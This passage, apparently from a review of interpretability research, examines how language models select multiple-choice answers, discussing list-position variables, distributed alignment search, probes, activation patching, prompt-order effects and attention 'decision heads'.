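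They also built a simple formula to predict the probabilities Gemma-2 2B gives the items. When the formula used only position, treated as an exact index, its predictions had a similarity of 0.44 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving every item the same probability did better, at 0.50. Combining a blurred position with the other two kinds of information reached 0.95.

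This matters less for a list of four options, since earlier studies found that position explains the model's behaviour well with two or three groups. But it suggests that a model choosing among 20 options might find the right one and still output the letter of a neighbouring option.

The information that models use to supplement position depends on the order of the words within a pair. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can hold a record of Tim, which helps the model answer "What does Tim love?" For "Who loves tea?", the answer comes first in the pair, and the causal mask prevents the token "Tim" from holding a record of tea. Models then relied more on a direct pointer to the answer word. Answer labels also come first, as "C" does before "white". If labels work like the names, the main supplement to the position "third" would be a pointer to the label "C".

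Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished such a pointer from a finished answer by using a counterfactual answer that wasn't in the original prompt, such as "cod". When they patched Gemma's final token just before retrieval, the model didn't output that word, but it did when they patched one layer later. The earlier patch apparently failed because it carried a pointer to a word that wasn't in the prompt, while the later patch carried the word itself.

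### A causal model with two variables

Mueller and colleagues turned the third view into a testable prediction. They wrote it as a causal model, here a tiny program with two variables whose values an experimenter can replace:

```
position = place of the right option in the list    # ordering variable
letter   = symbol printed at that place             # answer variable
```

The ordering variable is named after Dai and colleagues' ordering IDs. The program specifies only what happens once the model has a position, not how the model judges the options.

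In the pink salmon example, the counterfactual prompt moves the correct option and uses new letters, so replacing the position should give C and replacing the letter should give F. Mueller and colleagues score a patch by the share of prompt pairs in which the language model outputs exactly the letter the program predicts.

The main scores average this contrast with the two simpler ones, so the table shows what a whole-state patch at the final token would score if the state carried only one kind of information. These values apply if the contrasts count equally, the new letters don't occur in the base list, and the model keeps its original answer when a pointer fails.

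| What the patched state carries | Ordering score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| List position | 100% | 33% |
| Pointer to a label | 67% | 33% |
| Finished letter | 33% | 100% |
| Nothing about the answer | 33% | 0% |

Only ordering scores well above 67% are hard to explain without a stored position. A score of 60% is weak evidence for one, because a model that stores a pointer to a label instead could score higher.

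### How distributed alignment search works

Swapping a whole state can't replace the position and leave the letter alone if the state contains both. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, tries to find a part of the state that contains only the variable in question. It works like this:

1. Choose a token, a layer and a number of directions, k. Start with k random directions at right angles to each other.
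2. Run the base and counterfactual prompts and save both states at that token and layer.
3. Rotate both states so that the chosen directions become the first k coordinates.
4. Replace the base state's first k coordinates with those of the counterfactual state, then rotate the result back.
5. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the letter that the causal model predicts.
6. Adjust the directions to make that letter more probable, and repeat with other training pairs. The language model itself doesn't change.
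7. Test the final directions on new pairs.

If the columns of a matrix U are the k directions, the swap is

```
new state = base + U · Uᵀ · (counterfactual − base)
```

For example, in a state with only two numbers, position might lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and everything else along (−0.8, 0.6). If the base state is (5, 0) and the counterfactual state is (2, 6), rotation turns them into (3, −4) and (6, 2). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the counterfactual's gives (6, −4), which rotates back to (6.8, 2.4). This state has the counterfactual's position and the base's value for everything else. Swapping the first number without rotating would give (2, 0), which has neither state's value for either quantity.

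Mueller and colleagues used 16 directions for the position and half of the state's dimensions for the letter. On colour questions they trained for eight passes over about 300 examples.

They compared DAS with four alternatives. The simplest swaps the whole state vector and needs no training. The other three divide the vector into units and train a mask that selects which units to swap. One uses the vector's individual numbers ("neurons") as units, another uses the directions found by PCA, and the third uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents the vector with a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

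### The position scores

Each cell below gives the ordering score in percent at the best layer, then the average over all layers. For each layer, Mueller and colleagues used whichever of the tested tokens scored higher.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B, colours | Llama-3.1 8B, colours | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, colours | Gemma-2 2B, ARC-Easy | Llama-3.1 8B, ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 93 / 77 | 91 / 77 | 100 / 78 | 88 / 76 | 84 / 74 |
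| Neurons | 84 / 63 | 73 / 66 | 99 / 60 | 80 / 63 | 82 / 69 |
| PCA | 81 / 52 | 74 / 53 | 100 / 54 | 81 / 64 | 83 / 72 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 / 51 | 65 / 58 | not tested | 70 / 54 | 67 / 55 |
| Whole vector | 77 / 44 | 68 / 46 | 99 / 49 | 74 / 43 | 72 / 47 |

The most convincing result may be the 99% from patching Qwen's whole vector. At the best layer, this ordinary patch, with no trained directions, makes Qwen behave almost exactly as if only the position had changed. The result covers only pairs that Qwen answers correctly.

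In Llama, the whole vector scores 68% on colour questions, about what a pointer to a label would score. DAS scores 91%, which can't come from the two easy contrasts alone. Even if both reached 100%, the third contrast, which changes position and letters together, would need at least 73% to bring the average to 91%. For Gemma's average of 93%, it would need at least 79%.

The colour test set has only 50 questions, so a gap of two or three points between methods means little. Mueller and colleagues suspect that PCA did poorly there because about 100 training questions were too few to find good components. On ARC-Easy, with far more data, PCA nearly matches DAS in Llama.

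The answer scores are weaker evidence about the path. On colour questions, DAS averages 95% in Gemma, 94% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, compared with 61%, 77% and 35% for the whole vector. At their best layers, both methods reach at least 95% in all three models. But a whole-vector patch at the final token always succeeds after the last layer. The label token also contains its own printed letter from the start, so finding a letter there in an early layer doesn't show that the model has chosen an answer.

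### From the label to the final token

Mueller and colleagues looked for the two variables at the label of the right option and at the final token. In Gemma, DAS isolated the position in the middle layers, first at the label and then at the final token. This analysis used only prompts that changed both the position and the letters, so a pointer or a finished letter can't explain the result. The final token receives the position before it has the letter, which fits the third view.

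The nearest published layer numbers come from a different task. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that in layers 16 to 18 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B, the final token accumulates the information used for retrieval. List position may reach the final token at a similar depth on multiple-choice questions, but the layers may differ, as they did between Olmo and Llama.

Finding the list position at the label "C" in "C white" doesn't mean that the model has marked C as right, because the label token can't attend to the option after it. The experimenter selects that label because they already know the answer. All four labels could store their own position numbers in the same form, and the model would still need to determine which number to send to the final token.

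The experiment also doesn't show how the position reaches the final token. The model could copy "third" from the label to the "white" token and then to the final token, or it could first locate "white" from the final token and then get the position from the label. Mueller and colleagues didn't test the option's text or the line break after it, so the position may also be present at those tokens.

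### Could the training create the position?

DAS trains its directions to produce the output that the causal model predicts, so a high score might partly reflect structure that the training created. This risk grows when arbitrary reversible functions replace the rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a function can align any algorithm with any neural network that solves the task.

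The proof assumes that every prompt leaves a different internal state and that, for every output, some state leads to it. A sufficiently flexible function can then identify the prompts from their states, work out what the algorithm would answer, and insert a state that leads to that answer. In the experiment, the model then appears to run the algorithm, although the function is computing the answer.

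Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that tracks the order of the two names in sentences where John gives something to Mary. With flexible nonlinear functions, they got perfect or nearly perfect scores even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) covers a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, whose organisers faced the same question. It describes two extensions of DAS, both from one team. One passes the features through the nonlinear function tanh, and the other also adds a small MLP during training. The cells again show the score at the best layer and the average score, in percent.

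| Method | Llama, position | Llama, letter | Qwen, position | Qwen, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 91 / 77 | 100 / 94 | 100 / 78 | 95 / 86 |
| DAS with tanh | not submitted | not submitted | 100 / 78 | 98 / 90 |
| DAS with MLP and tanh | 94 / 81 | 100 / 95 | 100 / 81 | 98 / 89 |

The gains on multiple choice are small, and the team submitted nothing for Gemma. Arad and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues in warning that expressive methods can find variables the model doesn't have, and they call for further checks. The MLP is active only during training, which may limit the problem, but a better score alone can't show that the method has found something the model uses.

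Training 16 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions means fitting tens of thousands of numbers to about 300 examples, so the directions could overfit. The usual defence is to test on held-out examples, and Mueller and colleagues do test on separate questions. But Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear functions also passed ordinary held-out tests, and failed only when the test sentences used names that never appeared in training. A comparable test for multiple choice would train the directions with some letters and test them with others. If the directions encode list position, they should still work with the new letters.

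Linear maps are much less able to add structure that the model lacks. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the success of these maps roughly followed the language model's progress during training and came close to perfect only at the end. They sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also learn part of the task. A linear method can also miss a variable that the model stores in a curved form. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) mention small recurrent networks that store symbol sequences this way, but say that no one had yet found such a variable in a pretrained large language model.

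Mueller and colleagues' arithmetic experiment shows that linear DAS doesn't always find the variable researchers are looking for. They searched for a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition, again with 16 directions but about 30,000 training examples. DAS reached at most 35% in Gemma and 65% in Llama. In Llama, it seemed to succeed when the two sums differed in the carry, probably because it had found the tens digit of the answer, which changed along with the carry. With random pairs of sums, it failed completely. The colour questions avoid this problem by changing the position and the letters together.

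The baselines are a stronger reply because they depend less on training, or not at all. Qwen's 99% comes from swapping whole vectors, so no trained direction could have created it. For Llama, the best support comes from ARC-Easy, where PCA reaches 83% and DAS 84%. PCA finds its directions without using the causal model, although the mask that selects among them uses it. For the average to reach 83%, the score must be at least 49% on the contrast that changes both position and letters, where a pointer to a missing letter should score close to zero. Llama's 91% on colour questions depends more on trained directions. Repeating the search for those directions on a copy of Llama with random weights would show how much of the score training the directions can produce by itself.

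## Fourth view: the winner is chosen while the options are read

Wong and colleagues examined the line breaks that end the options, which neither Wiegreffe and colleagues nor Mueller and colleagues did. A line break comes directly after a complete option, so a model that evaluates the options one by one could store each result there. Wong and colleagues looked for these results in two fairly small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On their account, the model evaluates each option at the line break that ends it and has a winner as soon as it has read the last option. It turns the winner into a letter only later, shortly before the output.

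"While the options are read" refers to the order of the tokens, not of the layers. Because of the causal mask, the state at the second line break is the same in every layer whatever text comes after it. If that state marks the second option as right, the model has made this judgement without the third and fourth options or the word "Answer". The layer still affects whether the model can use the mark, because a head in layer 15 can't read a mark that first appears at the line break in layer 20.

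### A probe for each option

Wong and colleagues applied their per-option probe, trained on ARC-Easy's science questions, to the colour questions. In the middle-to-late layers, it separated right options from wrong ones perfectly.

This answers part of the word-matching objection. In science questions, the right option usually isn't a word from the question, so the direction the probe found must correspond to something more general than repeated words, such as "this option fits".

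But the objection also applies to the model. In a colour question, Llama could detect that "white" has occurred before and store the result in the same direction it uses for a correct science answer. The probe would then measure a general signal that the model produced by a shortcut. Only questions that also name a distractor, like the one about a ribbon and a button, could rule this out.

Science questions also have cues, but weaker ones. In a question about plants, an option about sunlight is more closely related to the topic than one about magnets, and a probe could learn to detect that relation. The same probe would still do well on colour questions, because the correct option, such as "white", repeats a word in the question.

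### Position first, letter later

Wong and colleagues trained another probe to find out when the model has an overall winner. This probe has four outcomes, one for each answer. They applied it at several tokens after the list, from the last option's line break to the open bracket where the model outputs its letter.

With ordinary labels, the first option is always A and the third is always C, so the probe could have learned either the position or the letter. Wong and colleagues therefore tested it on science questions with permuted letters. Suppose the options are listed as C white, B grey, A black, D brown, and white is correct. The probe is following the position if it gives the outcome it learned for "first and A", and the letter if it gives the one for "third and C".

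Right after the last option, the probe followed the position rather than the letter, but near the final token it switched to the letter. Wong and colleagues point out that this agrees with Mueller and colleagues' finding that the model stores a list position, although Wong's group found the position before the final token.

The test is less conclusive about what the state lacks. The probe at the last line break learned from examples in which position and letter always agreed, so it may have relied on whichever was easier to read. The letter could still be encoded in another direction. A probe trained on permuted lists to predict only the letter would be a better check. Wong and colleagues also describe the early choice as a winner "in content space", but a probe with four outcomes can't show whether the state also contains "white".

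### Changing one direction at the line breaks

Both probes are observational, so Wong and colleagues followed them with patches. At an option boundary, they changed only the component along the per-option probe's direction:

```
s = w · r
new r = r(receiving) + [s(supplying) − s(receiving)] · w
```

Here r is the state at the line break and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The patch gives the receiving state the same score as the supplying state and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. They applied it at the line breaks after the right option and after the option that had traded places with it. For comparison, they also replaced the whole vectors at the same tokens.

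The correct option, white, is labeled A in the supplying prompt and C in the receiving prompt, because either the symbols or the contents have moved. The table gives the faithfulness of each patch, measured on the logit of A.

| What moved | Matched by | Llama, one direction | Llama, whole vector | Qwen, one direction | Qwen, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Content | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
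| Symbols | Symbol | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Content | Content | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Content | Symbol | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

When Wong and colleagues matched the options by symbol, changing one direction out of thousands at two line breaks moved Llama at least three quarters of the way to the other letter. The same patch moved Qwen less than halfway. Matching by content had almost no effect in either model, except in one case where it pushed the model the wrong way.

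This is surprising given the probe results. The four-way probe suggests that the model tracks a position until late in the prompt, while the effects of the one-direction patches seem to follow the symbol. Wong and colleagues suggest that an option boundary holds both a high-dimensional record of the content and a small component tied to the symbol. They think later attention heads could use this small component as a local routing signal to connect the winning option to its letter.

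### A mark that needs no letter

A plain correctness mark would produce the same pattern. Copying white's score to white changes almost nothing, while copying it to black, which now has the label A, makes A the answer. So the difference between the two ways of matching doesn't show that the signal is tied to a symbol. The symbol-matched results are the informative ones, and they show that the mark affects the answer, strongly in Llama and moderately in Qwen.

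The −0.28 suggests that Llama's mark varies with an option's position in the list. That score occurs only when the content moves, which also changes the options' positions. When only the symbols move, white stays first in the list, and the score is −0.01. For example, black might get a lower score when it follows white than when it comes first. Copying this lower score to black at the top of the list would push A down.

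The whole-vector patches give better evidence about letters. When the symbols move and the options are matched by content, only the letters can make the line break after white differ between the two prompts. Replacing the two line breaks still produced the full rise in A's logit in Llama (1.02) and about three quarters of it in Qwen (0.76), even though the label printed beside white was C. The line break after an option must therefore carry information about that option's letter, which later layers use. This information could be the letter itself or a pointer to the label.

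Wong and colleagues write that their results don't require the output symbol to be explicitly represented at the end of an option. Strictly speaking, a pointer to the letter would not represent it explicitly, but with either a pointer or the letter itself, the link between "white" and A already exists at the line break. The model may not yet have selected that link for output. Each of the four line breaks can hold its own letter, and the four-way probe would find no winning letter until the final token had retrieved one of them.

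If each line break holds a correctness mark and a letter, and the final token copies the letter from the line break with the highest mark, then the one-direction patches should score near 0 when matched by content and near 1 when matched by symbol. The whole-vector patches should all score near 1, because they always move the mark and the letter A together. Seven of the eight whole-vector scores are at least 0.70, which fits this prediction reasonably well.

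The eighth score, 0.18, doesn't fit. In that test, Llama received white's line break at the end of "A black", the first option in the list. Wong and colleagues think that the whole vector clashed with its new surroundings, while the one-direction patch left those surroundings mostly intact. That may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. When the symbols moved and the options were matched by symbol, white's line break also went to the end of "A black", and the score was 0.94. The position didn't match then either, so the clash should have been worse.

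Qwen does not have this problem, and its best result, 0.91, is in this condition. Wong and colleagues conclude that the two models store and route their summaries of the options differently. Patching one direction in Qwen also recovers much less than patching the whole vector, so its evaluation of an option may be spread over several directions.

Copying white's score to the line break after "B grey" could separate the two readings. The model should answer B if the score is a plain mark, but the copy should push it towards A if the score carries white's old symbol.

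### Does the model use this direction normally?

A patch along a single direction can also change the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that use the same formula and called this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first distinguishes right options from wrong ones, but no later component uses it. The second can change the output, but is 0 for every option. A right option has the state (2, 0) and a wrong one has (−2, 0). Their scores along the diagonal direction (1/√2, 1/√2) are √2 and −√2, so patching from the right option to the wrong one along this direction adds (2, 2) to the wrong option's state, which becomes (0, 2). The output changes because the second number is now 2, even though that number plays no role when the model runs without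 a patch.

Wong and colleagues' direction is less exposed to this problem. Weighting the second number doesn't help a probe tell right from wrong, because that number is the same for both. In the example, the probe's direction would be (1, 0), and patching along it would correctly have no effect. The risk is higher for methods like DAS, which search for directions that change the output. Makelov and colleagues also argue that patches in the residual stream, where Wong and colleagues made theirs, are less prone to the illusion than patches inside an MLP.

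Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute the term and regard such effects as facts about how networks distribute information over many neurons. They show that a direction that plainly carries the signal in Makelov and colleagues' own toy network would also count as illusory under the definition. They also note that the patches inside GPT-2's MLPs produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they take as a failure to find anything relevant.

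*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that doesn't depend on a trained direction. The researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a question followed by a list, and asked it to pick the item of a certain kind. They suspected that the model marks each item as a match or not while reading it, so they tried to plant a match mark on a wrong item.

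Suppose the list contains a peach, a bus, a hammer and a drum, and the question asks for the fruit. The experiment goes as follows:

1. Replace the states of the last two tokens, at one layer, with those from a prompt that asks for the vehicle in the same list.
2. Replace the hammer's states in all layers with those from a prompt that asks for the tool.
3. Replace every other item's states with those from a prompt whose question that item doesn't fit.

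The hammer is now the only item that the model has processed under a question it fits. Neither the original question nor the one behind the last two tokens asks for a tool. If the model compared the items with the question only at the end, it should choose the bus or the peach. As long as step 1 used an early or middle layer, it consistently chose the hammer. (With the question after the list, the planted mark had little influence, as one would expect.)

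Word matching can't explain this result, because a question about tools doesn't contain the word "hammer". In that respect, the result supports the fourth view better than the colour questions do. But the model had to name the item itself, so the experiment doesn't show how a marked option leads to a letter. Sen Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the heads which compare items with the question, at the end of the prompt, stay partly active when the question comes first. The model may use both methods in parallel, usually relying more on the marks.

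### A readable winner with no effect

Wong and colleagues got a very different result when they used the four-way probe for patching. They replaced the part of a state that lies in the span of the probe's four weight vectors. This is the same swap as in DAS, except that the directions come from a probe that predicts the winner.

The patch did almost nothing at the line break after the last option, where the winner's position is readable, or at the word "Answer". Faithfulness rose sharply only at the final open bracket. It exceeded 1 there, meaning the patched model gave the new letter a higher logit than the run that supplied the patch did.

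The high score at the bracket is not very surprising, because the model computes its output from this token's state, and a probe that reads the winning letter there will probably find directions close to the ones that set the letters' logits. The lack of an effect from patching the earlier tokens is more informative, but only when the content has moved. When only the symbols move, white is in first place in both prompts, so the patch would replace "first" with "first" and change nothing even if the model relied completely on position. When the content moves, the patch should replace "third" with "first" and lead to the answer A if the model relies on position, but the effect was still negligible.

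A probe can therefore recover a winner from the state at a token even if replacing it there wouldn't change the model's output. Wong and colleagues conclude that the winner a probe can read after the last option doesn't by itself control the answer. On their reading, the words before the answer prompt the model to turn its judgements of the options into a new representation, which determines the letter.

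Another possibility is that the final token reads the separate marks instead of the summary at the last line break, so the patch would not change the information the model uses. This would explain why changing the marks at two option boundaries has a large effect while changing the recorded winner has none. It also fits the finding by Tulchinskii and colleagues that, without worked examples, the full stop and line break after an option were the best guide to the answer in Llama-3.1 8B. The model could also store the winner at several tokens, so that changing one copy isn't enough to change the answer. Patching all the tokens between the list and the bracket at once would test this.

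In other networks too, whether a probe can read information from a token does not reliably show whether patching that token changes the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the objects' tokens affected the count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes could read it easily, but patching these tokens had no effect, presumably because attention no longer passed the information on. The token from which these models produce their answer behaved much like the end of a multiple-choice prompt. A probe could read the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Earlier patches probably failed because attention was still writing new information into the token and could overwrite them.

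Even a probe that reads a property well may not identify the parts of the state that affect the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a model is being truthful. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the internal states into features, then intervened on the features most aligned with the probe's direction. This flipped the model's behaviour in 6.1% of cases. When they also took into account how active each feature was, the figure rose to 17.6%.

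### One direction against several

Wong and colleagues warn against comparing their two interventions too directly. The per-option patch changes one direction, while the winner patch changes up to four. If a model spreads its judgement of an option over ten directions, changing one of them may fail even though the judgement affects the answer. They recommend varying the number of directions or using the same number for both probes.

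*Encoded but Not Decoded*, a 2026 study of how language models handle syntax, found that pushing a state along a probe's direction changed nothing at any strength tested, while replacing the whole state affected the output. Qwen's option boundaries may be a milder case of this difference, with 0.38 for one direction and 0.91 for the whole vector. Llama shows the reverse, with 0.75 for one direction and 0.18 for the whole vector, so a larger patch doesn't always transfer more.

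The winner patch changed more directions than the per-option patch and still had less effect, so the difference in dimension, if anything, makes its failure harder to dismiss. But the comparison is also unfair because the per-option patch acted on two line breaks and the winner patch on one token at a time. A whole-vector patch at the last line break would help, because if it also had no effect, the number of directions couldn't explain the failure.

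### From four marks to one winner

Separate marks are enough when exactly one option fits, as in the colour questions, because the first option's line break can already hold a definite yes or no. In harder questions, several options may seem partly right, and the model has to compare them. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* makes the related point that whether an option is right can depend on later options, which its own line break can't attend to.

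Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, gives some idea of where in a network such comparisons take place. For each layer, he computed how the states at all pairs of tokens in a prompt vary together, and summarised the result as an effective rank:

```
effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ)
```

Here pᵢ is the share of the total variation along the i-th direction. The effective rank is 10 if the variation is spread equally over ten directions, and 1 if it all lies along a single direction. Across 14 models and 12 sets of questions, the effective rank fell to a minimum somewhere in the middle of the network and rose again in the later layers. The later layers also showed structured relations between the question and the options, and among the options. The models' preference for an answer became clear only well after the minimum.

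Changing the internal state of one option around the minimum could shift which option the model later preferred. As with the boundary patches, the model's choice depends on states stored at the individual options. Eliasof scored each option by the probability of its text, so his results don't involve answer letters. His maps also treat each pair of tokens symmetrically, so they can't show whether the model compares a late option with earlier ones as it reads or compares them only at the end of the prompt.

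## Is the choice made before the answer prompt?

The accounts so far differ on how much work is left for the final token. A model could score each option while reading the list, leaving the final token only to find the highest-scoring one. Or it could store the options without scoring them and compare them with the question at the end. Wong and colleagues' patches at the line breaks point to early scoring. Lieberum and colleagues guess that a content gatherer's query in Chinchilla holds a compressed form of the question, which would fit late comparison.

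On both accounts, an attention head at the final token picks out one option by matching its query against keys in the list. The accounts differ on whether the query or the keys depend on the question.

| | Early scoring | Late comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Option endings hold | A score that depends on the question | A description of the option |
| The final token's query holds | Much the same request for every question | What the question asks for |
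| If the question comes after the options | The options can't be scored as the model reads them | The method still works |

### Options that can't be scored alone

A LessWrong post argues that early scoring can't be the main way models answer multiple-choice questions. The argument concerns a "correct answer feature", a direction in the residual stream at the end of each option whose value indicates whether that option is right. For example, a question might ask which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors. If the first option is rock, it's right when the second is scissors and wrong when the second is paper. At the line break after "rock", the model hasn't read the second option, so the feature has no correct value yet.

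This rules out a feature that marks every option as correct or incorrect, but not a weaker kind of score. Suppose the first option always gets a neutral 0. The second option's line break can attend to both hands, so it can get +1 if its hand wins and −1 if it loses. The final token can then select the option with the higher score and always be right, even though the first option's score doesn't depend on whether rock wins.

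Longer lists can defeat even these provisional scores. Take a question that asks for the odd one out:

| A | B | C | D | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | cat | dog | horse | A |
| car | cat | truck | bus | B |

The two prompts are identical up to the end of "cat", so each of the words "car" and "cat" has the same score in both prompts. Taking the highest score can't give the right answer for both lists, because "car" would have to outscore "cat" in the first and "cat" would have to outscore "car" in the second. The model would have to store something else, such as information after "dog" that the first option is the odd one.

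Even then, the model could choose before the answer prompt, because the line break after the last option can attend to the whole list. So the argument from comparisons limits what each option can hold on its own, but it doesn't show that the model decides only at the final token.

The post's other, stronger argument concerns prompts that list the options before the question. The states at the options are then the same whatever the question is, so they can't encode which option fits it. The same problem arises to a lesser degree when an important detail follows the list. A model that answers such prompts correctly must use some method other than scoring the options as it reads them.

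But that method could operate before the final token. In an options-first prompt, the question's tokens can attend to the list of options. The model could already store "green" or "second option" at the question mark after "What color is the ribbon?", before the word "Answer" appears.

### The same heads in both orders

The author of the post tested whether models use different components when early scoring is impossible. The question-first prompt had the usual order, and the options-first prompt moved the question to just before "Answer: (". Both began with the line about a knowledgeable AI that Lieberum and colleagues had used. The experiment covered three pairings of model and task:

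- Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on ARC-Easy
- Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on a vocabulary task
- Llama 3.2 3B on a matching task, which asks which option is a given word

For each pairing and each order, the author ranked the attention heads by their direct effect on the right answer and kept the top heads that together supplied at least 80% of that effect. The lists for the two orders had the same strongest heads, ranked the same way, and very few heads appeared in only one list. The author concludes that the models probably use a similar mechanism for both orders, and that correct answer features can't be its main part because they're unavailable when the options come first.

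This conclusion goes further than the measurement supports, because ranking heads by direct effect favours those near the end of the path. Suppose that in one order a model scores "green" as it reads the list, and in the other it finds "green" by late comparison. Either way, the final token could end up with "second option", and the same correct letter head could then retrieve B. The two rankings would look alike even though the model had found the answer in different ways. Such a ranking can also place an important earlier head, like Chinchilla's main content gatherer, low or leave it out. The post concedes that the same heads could serve a circuit with a correct answer feature.

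The choice of pairings also matters. The author only kept those with at least 90% accuracy in both orders, which makes sense for a study of how models succeed. But it selects for models that can manage without early scores. Other results in the post show what this leaves out. On one of the four tasks tried, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6% with the question first to 55.2% with the options first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct fell from 80.8% to 44.4% on one task. These might be the cases where the model depends most on scoring options as it reads, and the comparison of heads excludes them. (The effect can also go the other way. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 41.8% to 74.8% on one task.)

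All the models are from the Llama 3 family, so the similarity might not hold elsewhere. But the experiment does show that models don't need early scoring, because some answer almost perfectly when early scoring is impossible, and they use mostly the same late heads.

The author's classification of the heads gives a further hint. Some heads attend from the final token to the label of the right option, and others to the line break after it. Some types of head appeared in both orders. If these include the heads that find the right line break, then in the options-first prompt their queries must depend on the question, because nothing stored at that line break depends on it. Patching these queries between two questions about the same list would test this directly.

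### Moving the evidence instead of the question

In the most extensive test of prompt order, *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) moved a different part of the prompt, the passage that contains the evidence. They gave 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters reading-comprehension questions. The question always came before the options, and the passage came either at the start of the prompt or after the options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last.

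The models could repeat the options about equally well with the passage first (93.5% correct) or last (94.7%), so forgetting the options doesn't explain the gap. The gap almost vanished in BERT-style models, which have no causal mask and therefore let every token attend to the whole prompt. Accuracy hardly changed when Ok and Lee removed the late passage altogether, so most of the models apparently got little from it, even though the final token could attend to all of it.

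This is evidence against a strong version of late comparison. If the final token could compare any option with any evidence, it shouldn't matter much whether the option tokens had already attended to the passage.

Ok and Lee then blocked the option tokens in passage-first prompts from attending to the passage, but left the final token able to attend to both. Accuracy dropped from 69.3% to 42.5%. They interpret this as evidence that the options need access to the passage. However, the drop is too large to have only that cause. The options also lack access to the passage when it comes after them or is removed, yet accuracy in those cases stays near 54.5%. The blocked models did 12 points worse, so the block probably also disrupted them in some other way.

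Their patching result is easier to trust, since accidental damage rarely improves accuracy. They took the states of the option tokens from the passage-first prompt and inserted them into the passage-last prompt, in the middle-to-late layers only. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points, about 40% of the gap. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. The model therefore does better when the option tokens' states already contain information from the passage, even when the final token can attend to the passage itself.

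This seems to conflict with the LessWrong experiment, where some models scored almost perfectly even though the option tokens had no access to the question. The results may differ because of how much information the final token has to carry. A request such as "find the word *table*" easily fits into one query, but a passage of several hundred words doesn't, and the model may be unable to pick out the relevant part until it has an option to check. In Ok and Lee's data, the gap was 6 to 7 points on the two datasets with short passages and 21 to 25 points on the two with longer ones. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the pattern is consistent with the final token supporting simple comparisons better than larger ones.

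When the passage comes after the options, the causal mask prevents the option tokens from holding the comparison between options and evidence. But the passage's tokens can attend to the options, so a sentence in the passage could encode that it supports option B. A late passage therefore doesn't force the whole comparison into the final step, contrary to their description. The poor results with late passages suggest only that these models make little use of passage tokens for the comparison.

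### Heads that copy the option they look at

Neither test of prompt order identifies the heads that read the options, but Sun and colleagues found such heads while studying how persuasion changes a model's answer. They gave four models factual questions with four options. Before the options, the prompt contained either a neutral sentence or an argument for a particular wrong answer. In one example, the right answer is Ferdinand Magellan, and the argument praises Christopher Columbus as a skilled navigator. They kept the cases in which the model answered correctly after the neutral sentence and switched to the promoted answer after the argument.

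The two prompts share the question, the options and their order. Sun and colleagues ran the persuasive prompt and replaced one head's output at the final token with its output from the neutral prompt. In Llama-3 8B, replacing the output of head L17H24 (head 24 in layer 17) raised the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points on average. The next most effective head raised it by 12 points. They call the few heads with large effects decision heads.

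A decision head attends mostly to the line breaks that end the options, whereas correct letter heads attend to the labels. To test whether L17H24 evaluates the options or just copies one, Sun and colleagues restored only its attention weights from the neutral run and kept the value vectors from the persuasive run. This raised the right answer's probability by 42 points, most of the effect of restoring the head's whole output. So the persuasive argument works mainly by changing where the head attends.

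| Model | Decision head | Gain from restoring the whole output | Gain from restoring attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | L17H24 | 47 points | 42 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | L29H11 | 66 points | 57 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | L18H19 | 36 points | 27 points |
| Qwen3 4B | L24H29 | 28 points | 20 points |
| Qwen3 4B | L24H31 | 36 points | 28 points |

The option endings already contain the information that the head copies. Their states form four clusters, one per option, along the directions that the head's value step can read. In Llama-3, this step passes on the option's identity almost unchanged. That identity could be a position or a letter, since the options always run from A to D.

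Sun and colleagues found no comparable clusters at the final token just before L17H24 acted. However, they searched only in the three directions that best describe the head's own output, so they would have missed a choice stored at that token in some other form. The missing clusters therefore don't establish that the answer arrives with this head.

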